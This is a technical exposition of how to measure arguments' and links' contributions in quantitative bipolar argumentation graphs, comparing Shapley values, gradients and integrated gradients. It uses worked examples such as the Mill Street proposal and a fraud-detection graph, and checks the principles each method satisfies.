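An argument can affect the topic in more than one way, which a single number for the argument doesn't show. Researchers have therefore also applied Shapley values to the links. *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic, 2017) studies graphs that contain only attacks, and divides the strength that an argument loses among the attacks on it. The paper sets out axioms for a reasonable measure and proves that the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies them. Under the counting semantics an attack can strengthen its target, so Al Anaissy and colleagues later extended the measure to allow negative shares. They also built an impact measure for arguments based on it.

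Amgoud and colleagues' measure covers only the attacks that target the argument directly. A similar measure applied to Mill Street would give the whole −0.375 to *b*'s attack on the proposal and nothing to *c*'s support for *b*. In *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) treat every attack and support in the graph as a player, however far it is from the topic. They call the results relation attribution explanations. The formula is the same as for arguments, except that a coalition is a set of links and $v$ is the change in the topic's strength when only those links are present. All the arguments stay in the graph, and the same proof shows that the contributions add up.

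Their opening example is a film whose rating starts at 0.5. A review with strength 0.9 supports the claim that a lead actor is good, which supports the film. The review also supports the claim that the director is good, which attacks the claim that the directing was bad, which in turn attacks the film. Finally, the review attacks the film's genre, which supports the film. Apart from the film and the review, every argument starts at 0.1. Under DF-QuAD the film ends at 0.951, and the links have these contributions:

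| Link | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Actor supports film | +0.247 |
| Review supports actor | +0.198 |
| Genre supports film | +0.022 |
| Director attacks "bad directing" | +0.016 |
| Review supports director | +0.014 |
| Review attacks genre | −0.012 |
| "Bad directing" attacks film | −0.034 |

A contribution function for arguments would return one positive number for the review. The links show that the review helped the film mainly through the actor and hurt it slightly through the genre. Counting only direct links can be a mistake, because the review's support for the actor, one step removed from the film, matters far more here than the genre's direct support.

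The extra detail appears only when some argument has more than one outgoing link. In a tree, every argument except the topic has exactly one. Deleting an argument then has the same effect on the topic as deleting its outgoing link in every coalition, so the two have equal contributions. On Mill Street, *b*'s attack gets −0.3125 and *c*'s support gets −0.0625, the same values as the arguments themselves.

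### What the sign of a link's contribution means

Yin and colleagues proved versions of efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom for links. They also proved dominance, which means that a link gets a larger contribution than another if it adds at least as much to every coalition and more to at least one. Their other results concern whether the sign of a contribution makes sense in a dispute, and depend on how many routes lead from the link to the topic.

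If a link has only one route to the topic, the sign of its contribution is predictable. A support's contribution cannot be negative if the route passes through an even number of attacks, and cannot be positive if the number is odd. The signs are reversed for an attack. Deleting a link with a positive contribution never raises the verdict, and deleting one with a negative contribution never lowers it. Changing the initial strength of the link's source argument cannot flip the contribution's sign. If the source has no other outgoing link, making it stronger never reduces the contribution's magnitude.

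These results hold because, with one route, the link cannot help the topic in some coalitions and hurt it in others. Its average effect therefore has the same sign as its nonzero effects in individual coalitions. The results require a semantics in which attacks never strengthen their targets and supports never weaken them. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* proves that DF-QuAD, QE and a restricted Euler-based semantics meet this condition in graphs without cycles. For graphs with cycles, this is only a conjecture.

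All of these guarantees can fail when there are several routes. In one of Yin and colleagues' counterexamples, an argument of strength 0.4 supports the topic directly and also supports an intermediate argument, which in turn supports two supporters of the topic and one attacker. All other arguments start at 0. Under DF-QuAD, the link to the intermediate argument has a contribution of +0.046, yet deleting it would raise the topic's strength from 0.384 to 0.4. The contribution is positive because the link raises the topic's strength in coalitions that lack the route through the attacker, and those coalitions outweigh the full graph in the average. If the first argument's strength rises to 0.7, the link's contribution becomes −0.028.

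A positive number therefore reliably indicates a link's effect on the actual verdict only if the link has a single route to the topic. An auditor can check the graph for other routes before computing anything.

### A fraud case

Yin and colleagues demonstrated the method at a realistic size on a graph that other researchers had built to detect fraud in online sales. The topic is the claim that a case is fraud, and 47 further arguments bear on it, all with initial strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the topic has a final strength of 0.254, below the threshold of 0.5, so the system does not treat the case as fraud.

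Since an exact calculation is impractical with 47 links, the team estimated each link's contribution from 1,000 random sets of the other links. Contributions were positive for 29 links and negative for 18. The largest in magnitude was −0.456, for the attack by the argument "It is not a fraud case". Links far from the topic had contributions of a few hundred-thousandths.

The published figures, however, are not quite Shapley values. They sum to −0.262, although the topic fell by only 0.246. The attack by "It is not a fraud case" shows what went wrong, because its exact contribution is easy to work out. Six arguments support "It is not a fraud case", for example that the suspect was below the age of criminal responsibility or was merely negligent. If $j$ of these supports are present, its strength is $1-0.5^{\,j+1}$, and its attack lowers the topic by half of that, whatever happens elsewhere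 in the graph. In a random order, $j$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6, which makes the average change

$$-\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac17\sum_{j=0}^{6}0.5^{\,j+1}\Bigr)\approx-0.429.$$

If instead every set of links is equally likely, each of the six supports is present half the time, and the average is

$$-\tfrac12\bigl(1-0.5\times0.75^6\bigr)\approx-0.456.$$

The published figure matches the second calculation. The difference of about 0.026 is roughly ten times the standard error expected from 1,000 correctly drawn samples, so chance does not explain it.

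An average over equally likely coalitions is called the Banzhaf index, after a measure of voting power. *Implementing Ranking-Based Semantics in ConArg* (2019) describes a tool that can rate arguments with either this index or the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index is a legitimate measure, but its results need not add up to the change in the verdict. Yin and colleagues state the correct probabilities in their text, but their printed algorithm calls only for a random sample of the other links. A program can avoid the problem by putting the links in random order and taking those that come before the one being scored.

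Their convergence test could not have revealed it. They measured how much the estimates changed as samples accumulated, using random graphs with 15 to 60 arguments and up to 1,760 links. The estimates settled within a few hundred samples, but estimates of the Banzhaf index settle too, so this doesn't show that the estimates approach the Shapley values. Checking the sum would have been more informative, since each link had its own samples and nothing forced the total to be right.

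The six supports for "It is not a fraud case" also show the sampling noise in the published estimates. They occupy identical positions and have equal strength, so by symmetry their contributions must be equal. The exact Shapley contribution of each is −0.0112, but the published estimates range from −0.0132 to −0.0164. The differences among these estimates are due to chance and don't justify ranking the six supports.

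Even exact numbers would give a slightly disappointing explanation, because the argument with the most influence on the verdict that the case is not fraud is "It is not a fraud case". An investigator would want to know which grounds made that argument strong. By itself it would lower the topic's strength by 0.25, and the six grounds roughly double its effect to 0.496. The grounds together are credited with only 0.067 of this, about 13 per cent, because a ground has an effect only in orders where the attacking argument comes before it, and because the grounds overlap. Making "It is not a fraud case" the topic would be more useful, and would divide the rise in its strength equally among the six grounds.

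### An argument generated by a language model

Yin and colleagues' second case has only five links. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for three arguments about the claim that children find it easy to learn a foreign language well, and specified how the arguments should be connected. ChatGPT also supplied the initial strengths: 0.8 for the claim, 0.6 for an argument that children lack the necessary cognitive maturity, 0.9 for one about the flexibility of young brains, and 0.7 for one about children immersed in a language early. The maturity argument attacks the claim and the immersion argument. The brain argument supports both, and the immersion argument supports the claim. Under QE, the claim's strength rises from 0.8 to 0.90.

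With five links, the exact calculation covers only 32 subgraphs. The brain argument's direct support for the claim gets +0.113, and its support for the immersion argument gets +0.008. The maturity argument's direct attack on the claim gets −0.108, and its attack on the immersion argument gets about −0.006. The immersion argument's support for the claim gets about +0.094. These values sum to the rise of 0.10.

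The team then added up the contributions along each route from the maturity argument to the claim. The route through the immersion argument comes to +0.088, so they conclude that it makes a positive contribution. That conclusion is doubtful, because nearly all of the +0.088 comes from the immersion argument's support for the claim, which would exist even if nobody had mentioned cognitive maturity. Both of the maturity argument's own links have negative contributions. The individual links give a sensible account of this dispute, but adding them along a route credits the maturity argument with support that it only weakened.

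### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Machine learning researchers often use Shapley values to explain how much each input feature, such as a loan applicant's income, contributed to a model's output. These SHAP scores have drawn much criticism, partly for how they handle a missing feature. A model usually needs a value for every input, so leaving a feature out means averaging the output over values it might have had. The result then depends on which values the analyst considers possible and how likely the analyst takes each to be. Some of the combinations of feature values may never occur in reality.

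This problem doesn't arise in an argument graph without cycles. Deleting arguments leaves a smaller graph, and the semantics determines its verdict without substitute values for the deleted arguments. Analysts who agree on the graph and the semantics will therefore compute the same contributions.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example in which exact SHAP scores rank two features the wrong way round. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the case to explain has both equal to 1. Whenever the first input is 1 the output is 1, whatever the second input is. If the first input is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. Averaging over unknown inputs gives 3/4 when neither is known, 1 when only the first is known, 5/4 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are. The SHAP scores are therefore

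$$\text{first input: }\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac34\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac54\bigr)=0,\qquad \text{second input: }\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

The input that determines the output gets a score of 0, and the one that makes no difference in this case gets all the credit. Such errors also occur outside this contrived model. On six small decision trees, the standard software gave some irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases.

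Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the characteristic function, not to Shapley's formula. They replace the average output with a test of whether the known features guarantee an output close enough to the actual one. In the example, the first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0. This diagnosis is encouraging for argument graphs, because their characteristic function doesn't average over unknown inputs. An argument that doesn't affect the topic in any subgraph gets exactly 0.

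But part of the problem remains, because positive and negative changes in different subgraphs can still cancel, or can outweigh what happened in the actual graph. In the earlier example where *e* supports one supporter and two attackers of the topic, an *e* of strength 1 leaves the verdict at 0.5, the same as if *e* were absent. Yet the Shapley contribution of *e* is −0.083, which comes from subgraphs without the supporter, where *e* strengthens only attackers. The supporter gets +0.25 and each attacker −0.083, so the contributions are useful for showing a conflict that can't be seen in the unchanged verdict. But the figure for *e* is misleading about the actual dispute, because *e* helped and harmed the topic equally.

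A subgraph can have a computable verdict and still be irrelevant. In the Mill Street example, half of the calculation concerns a debate in which someone has said that customers arrive by car but nobody has mentioned lost trade. A defender of the method can reply that the fact about customers could easily have come first. But in many debates an argument makes sense only as a reply, so an order that puts a rebuttal before the claim it rebuts describes a conversation that could not have happened.

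One remedy is to average only over orders in which every reply comes after its target. The contributions still add up to the change in the verdict, because the proof works for each order separately. In the Mill Street example, only one order remains, and it gives −0.25 to *b* and −0.125 to *c*, the same as intrinsic removal. Two independent attackers can come in either order, so redundant attackers still share the credit. Using only the order in which people actually spoke would be a mistake for most purposes. It would give the first of two redundant attackers −0.5 and the second 0, merely because one speaker was quicker.

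Even when people agree on the graph, they must also choose a characteristic function. *Coalitional games for abstract argumentation* sets the worth of a collection of arguments by combining the attacks among them with a user's preferences, which suits someone choosing what to say in a debate. The function $v$ used here measures changes in a graded score, but a council may care only about the decision. Suppose it rejects any proposal with a strength below 0.25. Under DF-QuAD, the claim about lost trade alone leaves the Mill Street proposal at exactly 0.25, and the claim about customers alone leaves it at 0.5, so neither is enough for rejection. Together they bring it down to 0.125. If a coalition counts as 1 when it leads to rejection and 0 otherwise, each argument gets half the credit, although their graded contributions differ by a factor of five.

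## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Removal and Shapley contributions both depend on deleting arguments, but a reviewer's doubts are often smaller than that. A councillor might accept that the shops' customers arrive by car (*c*) and only think that the claim deserves 0.45 instead of 0.5. The gradient contribution measures how fast the verdict responds to such adjustments. It is the partial derivative of the topic's final strength with respect to the contributor's initial strength:

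$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{\partial}_a(x)=\frac{\partial \sigma(a)}{\partial \tau(x)}.$$

If the gradient is −0.25 and all other initial strengths stay fixed, raising the contributor's initial strength by 0.04 lowers the topic's final strength by about 0.01. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* describes the typical use of gradients as finding small changes that would move the topic's final strength in a desired direction.

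A gradient is a rate, so it can be large for an argument that has no effect on the verdict. Suppose a topic starts at 0.5 and its only attacker has an initial strength of 0. Under DF-QuAD the verdict stays at 0.5, just as it would without the attacker. But the attacker's gradient is −0.5, because raising its initial strength above 0 would lower the verdict. Kampik and colleagues accordingly describe the gradient as a way to answer "a fundamentally different question" from the other contribution functions.

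### The chain rule and the backward pass

On Mill Street, DF-QuAD gives

$$\sigma(b)=\tau(b)+(1-\tau(b))\,\tau(c),\qquad \sigma(a)=\tau(a)\,(1-\sigma(b)).$$

Both contributors affect the proposal only through the final strength of *b* (lost trade), so the chain rule multiplies two slopes for each:

$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{\partial}_a(b)=\underbrace{-\tau(a)}_{-0.5}\cdot\underbrace{(1-\tau(c))}_{0.5}=-0.25,\qquad \mathrm{Ctrb}^{\partial}_a(c)=\underbrace{-\tau(a)}_{-0.5}\cdot\underbrace{(1-\tau(b))}_{0.5}=-0.25.$$

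The removal contribution of *b* was three times that of *c*, and its Shapley contribution five times, but the gradients are equal. Substituting the first formula into the second shows why:

$$\sigma(a)=\tau(a)\,(1-\tau(b))\,(1-\tau(c)).$$

Swapping the initial strengths of *b* and *c* would leave the verdict unchanged. The proposal's gradient with respect to its own initial strength is 0.25.

Under QE the gradients are −0.260 for *b* and −0.104 for *c*, so the equality depends on the semantics. Sensitivity also varies a good deal between semantics. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) finds that an attacker's or supporter's initial strength dominates the outcome under DF-QuAD, and that the Euler-based semantics is the least sensitive. When a topic and its only attacker both have a base score of 0.5, the attacker's gradient is −0.5 under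 DF-QuAD, −0.32 under QE and −0.134 under the Euler-based semantics.

In a larger graph, a program can obtain every gradient at once. It first computes all the final strengths in the usual way, from the leaves to the topic. It then works back from the topic. Let $D(y)$ be the rate at which the topic's final strength changes with the final strength of $y$. Then

$$D(a)=1,\qquad D(y)=\sum_{z\,:\,y\to z} D(z)\,\frac{\partial\sigma(z)}{\partial\sigma(y)},\qquad \mathrm{Ctrb}^{\partial}_a(y)=D(y)\,\frac{\partial\sigma(y)}{\partial\tau(y)},$$

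where the sum covers every argument $z$ that $y$ attacks or supports. On Mill Street, $D(b)=-0.5$ and $D(c)=-0.25$. Multiplying $D(b)$ by 0.5 gives *b*'s gradient, and *c* is a leaf, so its gradient is simply $D(c)$.

The backward pass uses each link once, so fifty contributors need one forward and one backward pass, compared with fifty-one passes for removal and about $10^{15}$ for exact Shapley values. The same procedure is used to train neural networks, and Freedman and colleagues used it to train the model that scores their arguments. They compared a claim's final strength with the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false, 0.5 for uncertain) and passed the error back through DF-QuAD to the scores. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) takes similar derivatives with respect to weights on the links.

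### What the number of routes guarantees

In *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) developed a theory of these gradients for DF-QuAD. The properties they could prove for an argument depend on how many routes lead from it to the topic. An argument with no route to the topic has a gradient of 0.

If the only route is a direct link, an attacker's gradient is never positive and a supporter's is never negative. The size is

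$$\bigl|\mathrm{Ctrb}^{\partial}_a(x)\bigr|=\kappa\cdot\bigl(1-|g(x)|\bigr)\cdot\prod_{z}(1-\sigma(z)),$$

where the product covers the topic's other attackers if $x$ is an attacker, and its other supporters if $x$ is a supporter. The factor $\kappa$ is $\tau(a)$ when attack outweighs support at the topic and $1-\tau(a)$ when support outweighs attack. The middle factor is the fraction of a change in $x$'s initial strength that survives in its final strength. The product is what the other arguments on the same side leave over.

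If the only route passes through other arguments, the gradient is the product of such slopes along it. Its sign depends on whether the number of attacks on the route is even or odd, as with the Shapley contributions of links. With several routes, the backward pass still gives the exact gradient by adding their products, but these may have opposite signs, so the sign of the gradient is not guaranteed.

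For arguments with a single route, Yin and colleagues also argue that the gradient does not depend on the argument's own initial strength. The verdict would then be linear in that strength, so the gradient would predict large changes as well as small ones. Setting $\tau(x)$ to 0 would change the verdict by exactly $-\tau(x)$ times the gradient, a property they call completeness. This holds on Mill Street: half of −0.25 is −0.125, which is the zeroing contribution of both arguments. It follows that arguments with equal products of initial strength and gradient have equal effects when zeroed, and that an argument with a larger product has a larger effect.

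All of this can fail when an argument reaches the topic by several routes. In one example, every argument starts at 0.5, and an argument *d* supports two supporters of the topic. The gradient of *d* is 0.125, which predicts that the topic's strength will fall by 0.0625 if *d* drops to 0. It actually falls by 0.09375, from 0.96875 to 0.875, because the two supporters weaken together and each compensates less for the other. Adding an attacker of the topic with strength 0.15 makes the ranking wrong as well. The gradients predict a larger change in the verdict from zeroing the attacker (0.075) than from zeroing *d* (0.0625), but zeroing *d* changes it more (0.09375 against 0.075).

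Even the sign of the gradient can mislead. Suppose a topic starts at 0.1, and an argument *e* of strength 0.6 supports two supporters and one attacker of the topic, all three with initial strength 0. The topic finishes at 0.316, well above where it would be without *e*. But the gradient of *e* is −0.18, because the topic's strength peaks when *e* is at 0.5 and then falls. If *e* were at 0.4, the gradient would be +0.18. Yin and colleagues regard such violations as "a feature, not a bug", since an explanation faithful to the semantics has to reflect its irregular behaviour. That is fair when the question is whether to adjust *e* slightly, but the negative sign gives the wrong answer to whether *e* helped the topic.

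### A bend in the line

The single-route results also need a correction, because $\kappa$ can switch between $\tau(a)$ and $1-\tau(a)$ as an argument's strength changes. For example, suppose a topic has a base score of 0.8, an attacker of strength 0.9 and a supporter of strength 0.5. Attack outweighs support, so the topic's strength falls to 0.48 and the attacker's gradient is −0.8. By completeness, setting the attacker's strength to zero would raise the topic's strength by 0.72, to an impossible 1.2. It actually rises to 0.9, because the slope is only −0.2 once the attacker drops below 0.5 and support outweighs attack.

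The line is therefore straight only if the same side stays ahead at every argument the route reaches, or if each of those arguments starts at 0.5, where the two slopes are equal. The correction does not change the signs, except where an argument on the route starts at exactly 0 or 1.

The derivative does not exist at the bend. If the attacker and the supporter are both at 0.5, raising the attacker by 0.1 lowers the topic by 0.08, but lowering the attacker by 0.1 raises the topic by only 0.02. This contradicts Yin and colleagues' statement that the gradient always exists under DF-QuAD, and Kampik and colleagues' description of its influence step as differentiable. The formula in the 2023 theory gives −0.8 for the attacker and +0.2 for the supporter, which are the slopes when each argument's strength increases.

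Exact ties are likely when people or language models assign round numbers. Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem because only the claim has incoming links in their graphs, and it always starts at 0.5. Some other semantics have kinks at different points, though QE is smooth everywhere. Euler-based top counts only the strongest attacker, so when two attackers of strength 0.6 tie against a topic of 0.5, raising one of them changes the topic's strength with a slope of −0.127, while lowering it has no effect. Alfano and colleagues propose an influence function that cuts off its input at −1 and 1, and note that it has no derivative at those two points.

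### Tweets and a film

The first case study in the 2023 paper is a thread about the siege of a café in Sydney. The topic is a tweet reporting up to 20 hostages, and the replies attack or support it or one another. All initial strengths are 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the tweet finishes at 0.594, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system treats it as true. The replies have these gradients:

| Reply | Link | Gradient |
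|---|---|---|
| "yeah terrible" | supports the tweet | +0.375 |
| "pretty sure it was" | supports the tweet | +0.125 |
| "this number is ridiculous" | attacks "all reports say 13" | +0.0625 |
| "not convincing at all" | attacks "this number is ridiculous" | −0.0625 |
| "you are an insensitive idiot!" | attacks "this number is ridiculous" | −0.0625 |
| "nonsense" | attacks "pretty sure it was" | −0.125 |
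| "all reports say 13" | attacks the tweet | −0.4375 |

Every reply has a single route and every argument starts at 0.5, so the gradients predict changes of any size. For example, raising the initial strength of "all reports say 13" from 0.5 to 0.714 (an increase of 0.094/0.4375, or 0.214) would remove the tweet's margin of 0.094 and bring the verdict to exactly 0.5.

The gradients are accurate for this graph, but the graph has a weakness. "Yeah terrible" has three times the gradient of "pretty sure it was", mainly because someone contradicted the second reply but not the first. Yet "yeah terrible" expresses sympathy, which is no evidence about the number of hostages. Similarly, an insult counts as much as a real objection.

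The second case study uses the film graph. The gradients are 0.176 for acting, 0.159 and 0.156 for the two performances, 0.156 for directing and −0.21 for writing. Writing has the largest gradient in magnitude, but its initial strength is only 0.02, so zeroing it would raise the film's score by just 0.0042. Acting has an initial strength of 0.16, and zeroing it would lower the score by 0.0282, nearly seven times as much. Comparing the arguments' contributions therefore requires multiplying each gradient by the argument's initial strength, as the completeness property suggests. The gradients alone show where a given increase in initial strength would change the score most.

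### Saturation

Saturation occurs when an argument's effect is so near its maximum that a small change in its initial strength makes almost no difference. In the fraud graph, which Yin and colleagues analysed in an appendix, deleting the argument "It is not a fraud case" would raise the topic's strength from 0.254 to 0.75. But the argument's six supporters would keep its final strength at 0.984 even if its initial strength were 0. Only 1/64 of any change in its initial strength reaches its final strength, so its gradient is $-0.5/64$, or −0.0078.

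The argument on the losing side, "It is a fraud case", has a gradient of +0.499. Anyone reading the gradients as an explanation of the verdict would conclude that the strongest influence had favoured fraud. The same gradient is helpful to someone who wants to change the verdict, because raising the initial strength of "It is a fraud case" from 0.5 to 1 would lift the topic's strength to 0.504, just over the threshold. Reducing the initial strength of "It is not a fraud case" to 0 would raise the topic's strength by only 0.004.

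The paper tries to explain the verdict from the gradients. It reports 29 positive and 18 negative gradients, and suggests that the topic fell because the negative ones are larger on average. That cannot be right, because the positive gradients average at least 0.499/29, or 0.017, while the largest negative one is 0.0078 in size. Gradients at the final position carry little information about how the verdict got there.

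Saturation can also produce a gradient of exactly 0. If *c* in the Mill Street example had an initial strength of 1, it would raise *b* to 1 whatever *b*'s initial strength, and the proposal would fall to 0. *b*'s gradient would therefore be 0, even though deleting *b* would restore the proposal to 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, two full-strength attackers also each have a gradient of 0 and a removal contribution of 0. Under QE, Kampik and colleagues find that the two gradients add up to about −0.16, compared with a fall of 0.4 in the attacked argument's strength.

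A gradient of 0 may also mark a turning point. In the example that Kampik and colleagues use, *e* supports one supporter and two attackers of the topic, and the topic's strength is lowest when *e* is at 0.5. The curve is flat at that point, so *e* has a gradient of 0, although deleting it would raise the topic's strength from 0.375 to 0.5.

QE also has a flat spot wherever attack and support balance. If the topic is 0.5 and its attacker and supporter are both 0.6, both gradients are 0, yet deleting the attacker would raise the topic to 0.632. The curvature also makes QE gradients poor guides to larger changes. On Mill Street, the gradient of *c* predicts that zeroing *c* would raise the proposal by 0.052, but the actual rise is 0.032. An attacker that starts at 0 against a topic of 0.5 has a gradient of 0, although raising it to 1 would halve the topic's strength. A gradient near 0 is therefore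 weak evidence that an argument does not matter, especially under QE.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients is one remedy that machine learning researchers developed for saturation in neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and adds up the slopes along the way. It also applies to argument graphs if the baseline sets every contributor's initial strength to 0 and leaves the topic's initial strength unchanged. The calculations below are illustrations.

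Let $t$ run from 0 to 1, and multiply every contributor's initial strength by $t$. The integrated gradient of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_a(x)=\tau(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\sigma(a)}{\partial\tau(x)}\bigg|_{t}\,dt,$$

which is the initial strength times the average slope along the path. On Mill Street under DF-QuAD, *b* and *c* both stand at $0.5t$, and the slope for either one is $-0.5(1-0.5t)$. Therefore

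$$\mathrm{IG}_a(b)=\mathrm{IG}_a(c)=0.5\int_0^1 -0.5\,(1-0.5t)\,dt=0.5\times(-0.375)=-0.1875.$$

The two figures add up to −0.375, the whole change in the proposal's strength. This holds whenever the verdict changes smoothly along the path, because its total change is then the sum of the small changes due to each contributor. At the start of the path every contributor has a strength of 0 and no influence, so the topic begins at its initial strength.

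Integrated gradients also handle redundant attackers. For two attackers of strength 1 under DF-QuAD, the slope for each is $-0.5(1-t)$, which is steepest at $t=0$ and reaches 0 only at $t=1$. Integrating this slope gives each attacker −0.25, the same as its Shapley contribution.

On Mill Street, however, the Shapley contributions were −0.3125 and −0.0625, a different split with the same total. The difference comes from deleting arguments instead of zeroing them. If *b* is deleted, *c* has no effect, but if *b* is only zeroed, *c* lowers the proposal as much as *b* does without *c*. If we compute Shapley values by zeroing, *b* and *c* get −0.1875 each.

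That agreement holds more widely. Suppose each argument has one route to the topic and no bends occur. The DF-QuAD verdict is then a sum of products in which no initial strength appears twice. The slope for $x$ at point $t$, times $\tau(x)$, equals the average effect of switching $x$ on when each other argument is on with probability $t$. A particular set $S$ of the other $n-1$ contributors is on with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}$, and

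$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,dt=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the Shapley weight. Under QE the verdict does not have this form. Integrated gradients give *b* −0.098 and *c* −0.035, while Shapley values computed by zeroing give −0.107 and −0.026.

For large graphs this can save a lot of work. Evaluating the slopes at fifty points along the path takes a hundred passes, regardless of the number of contributors. For Mill Street under DF-QuAD, a single evaluation at the midpoint gives the exact result because the slope changes at a constant rate.

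The method always gives 0 to an argument with an initial strength of 0, even if its supporters make it decisive. Bends can also make the scores add up to the wrong total. In the earlier example of a topic at 0.8 with an attacker and a supporter both at 0.5, the attacker and supporter stay tied along the whole path, so neither slope exists at any point after the start. A program that used the slopes for increases would give the attacker −0.4 and the supporter +0.1, a total of −0.3, even though the verdict did not move.

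## Which properties each method satisfies, and where they conflict

Under DF-QuAD, the claim that the shops on Mill Street would lose trade (*b*) gets −0.375 from removal, −0.25 from intrinsic removal, −0.3125 from Shapley values and −0.25 from the gradient. No experiment could show which number is right, because "contribution" has no meaning until someone defines it. But researchers can state what they expect of any contribution function and check which methods meet those expectations. Kampik and colleagues did this for the four methods under five semantics and found that none meets every expectation. Some of the expectations contradict each other, so no method can meet them all.

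### The principles

Write $\sigma_{x\leftarrow\varepsilon}(a)$ for the topic's final strength after the initial strength of $x$ has been reset to $\varepsilon$. The principles are:

- *Contribution existence.* If $\sigma(a)\neq\tau(a)$, then $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)\neq 0$ for at least one argument $x$ other than the topic.
- *Quantitative contribution existence.* The contributions of all arguments other than the topic add up to $\sigma(a)-\tau(a)$.
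- *Directionality.* If no path leads from $x$ to $a$, then $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)=0$.
- *Local faithfulness.* For some $\delta>0$, the following holds for every possible $\varepsilon$ within $\delta$ of $\tau(x)$. If $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)<0$, then $\sigma_{x\leftarrow\varepsilon}(a)$ is above $\sigma(a)$ when $\varepsilon<\tau(x)$ and below it when $\varepsilon>\tau(x)$. If $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)>0$, the reverse is true.
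- *Quantitative local faithfulness.* Changing the initial strength of $x$ by a small amount $\eta$ changes the verdict by $\eta\cdot\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)$, plus an error that shrinks faster than $\eta$.
- *Counterfactuality.* $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)$ is negative, zero or positive only if $\sigma_G(a)-\sigma_{G\setminus x}(a)$ is negative, zero or positive respectively.
- *Quantitative counterfactuality.* $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)=\sigma_G(a)-\sigma_{G\setminus x}(a)$.

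The quantitative form of each principle implies its plain form. Local faithfulness places no condition on a contribution of 0, because 0 may mean either that $x$ has no effect or that its effect changes direction at this point. A method satisfies a principle under a semantics only if the condition holds in every graph without cycles, so a single counterexample shows that the method violates the principle.

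| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | Euler-based* | Euler-based* | all five | QE, Euler-based |
| Quantitative contribution existence | none | none | all five | none |
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
| Local faithfulness (both forms) | none | none | none | all five |
| Counterfactuality (both forms) | all five | none | none | none |

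The gradient results assume that the derivative exists, but it does not exist at the bends described earlier. The asterisks mark corrections to two cells where Kampik and colleagues also list QE, which a counterexample below shows is wrong.

Removal, Shapley values and gradients each have one principle that no other method satisfies under all five semantics. This is less impressive for removal and gradients, because quantitative counterfactuality is the definition of the removal contribution and quantitative local faithfulness is the definition of a derivative. Kampik and colleagues decline to write a matching principle for intrinsic removal because it would be "arguably pointless", and the same could be said of these two. The plain forms of these two principles are more informative, since they concern only signs and another method might have satisfied them. The Shapley principle, quantitative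 contribution existence, does not define Shapley values, because a rule that credited the whole change to one argument would also satisfy it.

In 2026, Yin and colleagues adapted one of these principles, counterfactuality, to comparisons between two topics. Removal again satisfied it, while Shapley values and gradients did not.

### Where the failures come from

Most failures of contribution existence occur because the effects of arguments overlap. With the two full-strength attackers, removal and gradients fail under DF-QuAD, under squared DF-QuAD, which uses the same products, and under Euler-based top, which counts only the strongest attacker. QE and the Euler-based semantics add strengths, so each attacker still affects the result.

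Removal still fails under QE, however, even though QE adds strengths. Suppose *p* has strength 1 and attacks a topic that starts at 0.5. Two other attackers of the topic, *q* and *q′*, start at 0. An argument *r* of strength 1 supports both of them, and *p* attacks both. Under QE the support from *r* and the attack from *p* cancel, so *q* and *q′* stay at 0, and *p* alone lowers the topic to 0.25. If *p* is deleted, only *r* acts on *q* and *q′*, so they rise to 0.5 each. Their strengths add up to 1, which again lowers the topic to 0.25. Deleting *r*, *q* or *q′* changes nothing. Every removal contribution is therefore 0, although the topic lost half its strength. The intrinsic contributions are also all 0.

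This is Lewis's preemption case as an argument graph, with *q* and *q′* as the assassins who hold back. The published proof requires a direct attacker or supporter that has nonzero strength and no indirect influence on the topic, but here *p* has indirect influence, and *q* and *q′* have zero strength. The gradient of *p* is −0.25 and its Shapley contribution is −0.171, so both methods identify *p*. The failure occurs only when some arguments start at 0 and could rise. If every argument starts above 0, none can finish at 0 under QE, and deleting the last direct attacker or supporter in the order of calculation always changes the verdict. Under the Euler-based semantics, an argument that starts at 0 can never rise, so the original result still holds.

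Removal and Shapley contributions violate local faithfulness because they compare the verdict with and without an argument, whereas the principle concerns the effect of a small change in the argument's current strength. The two effects can have opposite signs when the verdict first falls and then rises as the argument gets stronger. In one of Kampik and colleagues' QE examples, an argument has a removal contribution of −0.011 and a gradient of +0.030. The effects can also differ where a small change in the argument's strength leaves the verdict unchanged. In a DF-QuAD example, deleting an argument would lower the verdict by 0.32, but strengthening it would not raise the verdict at all.

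Counterfactuality fails for a different reason in each method. Intrinsic removal ignores the support an argument receives, so it gives 0 to an attacker that starts at 0, even when support makes that attacker strong enough to weaken the topic. Shapley values average over subgraphs, and the average can have the opposite sign to the effect in the full graph. In a DF-QuAD example, deleting an argument would raise the topic's strength by 0.011, yet the argument's Shapley contribution is +0.002. The gradient measures how the topic would respond to a small change in an argument's starting strength, which can differ from the effect of deleting the argument. Under the Euler-based semantics, deleting an attacker that starts at 0 changes nothing, but if the attacker has a full-strength supporter and the topic starts at 0.5, its gradient is −0.453.

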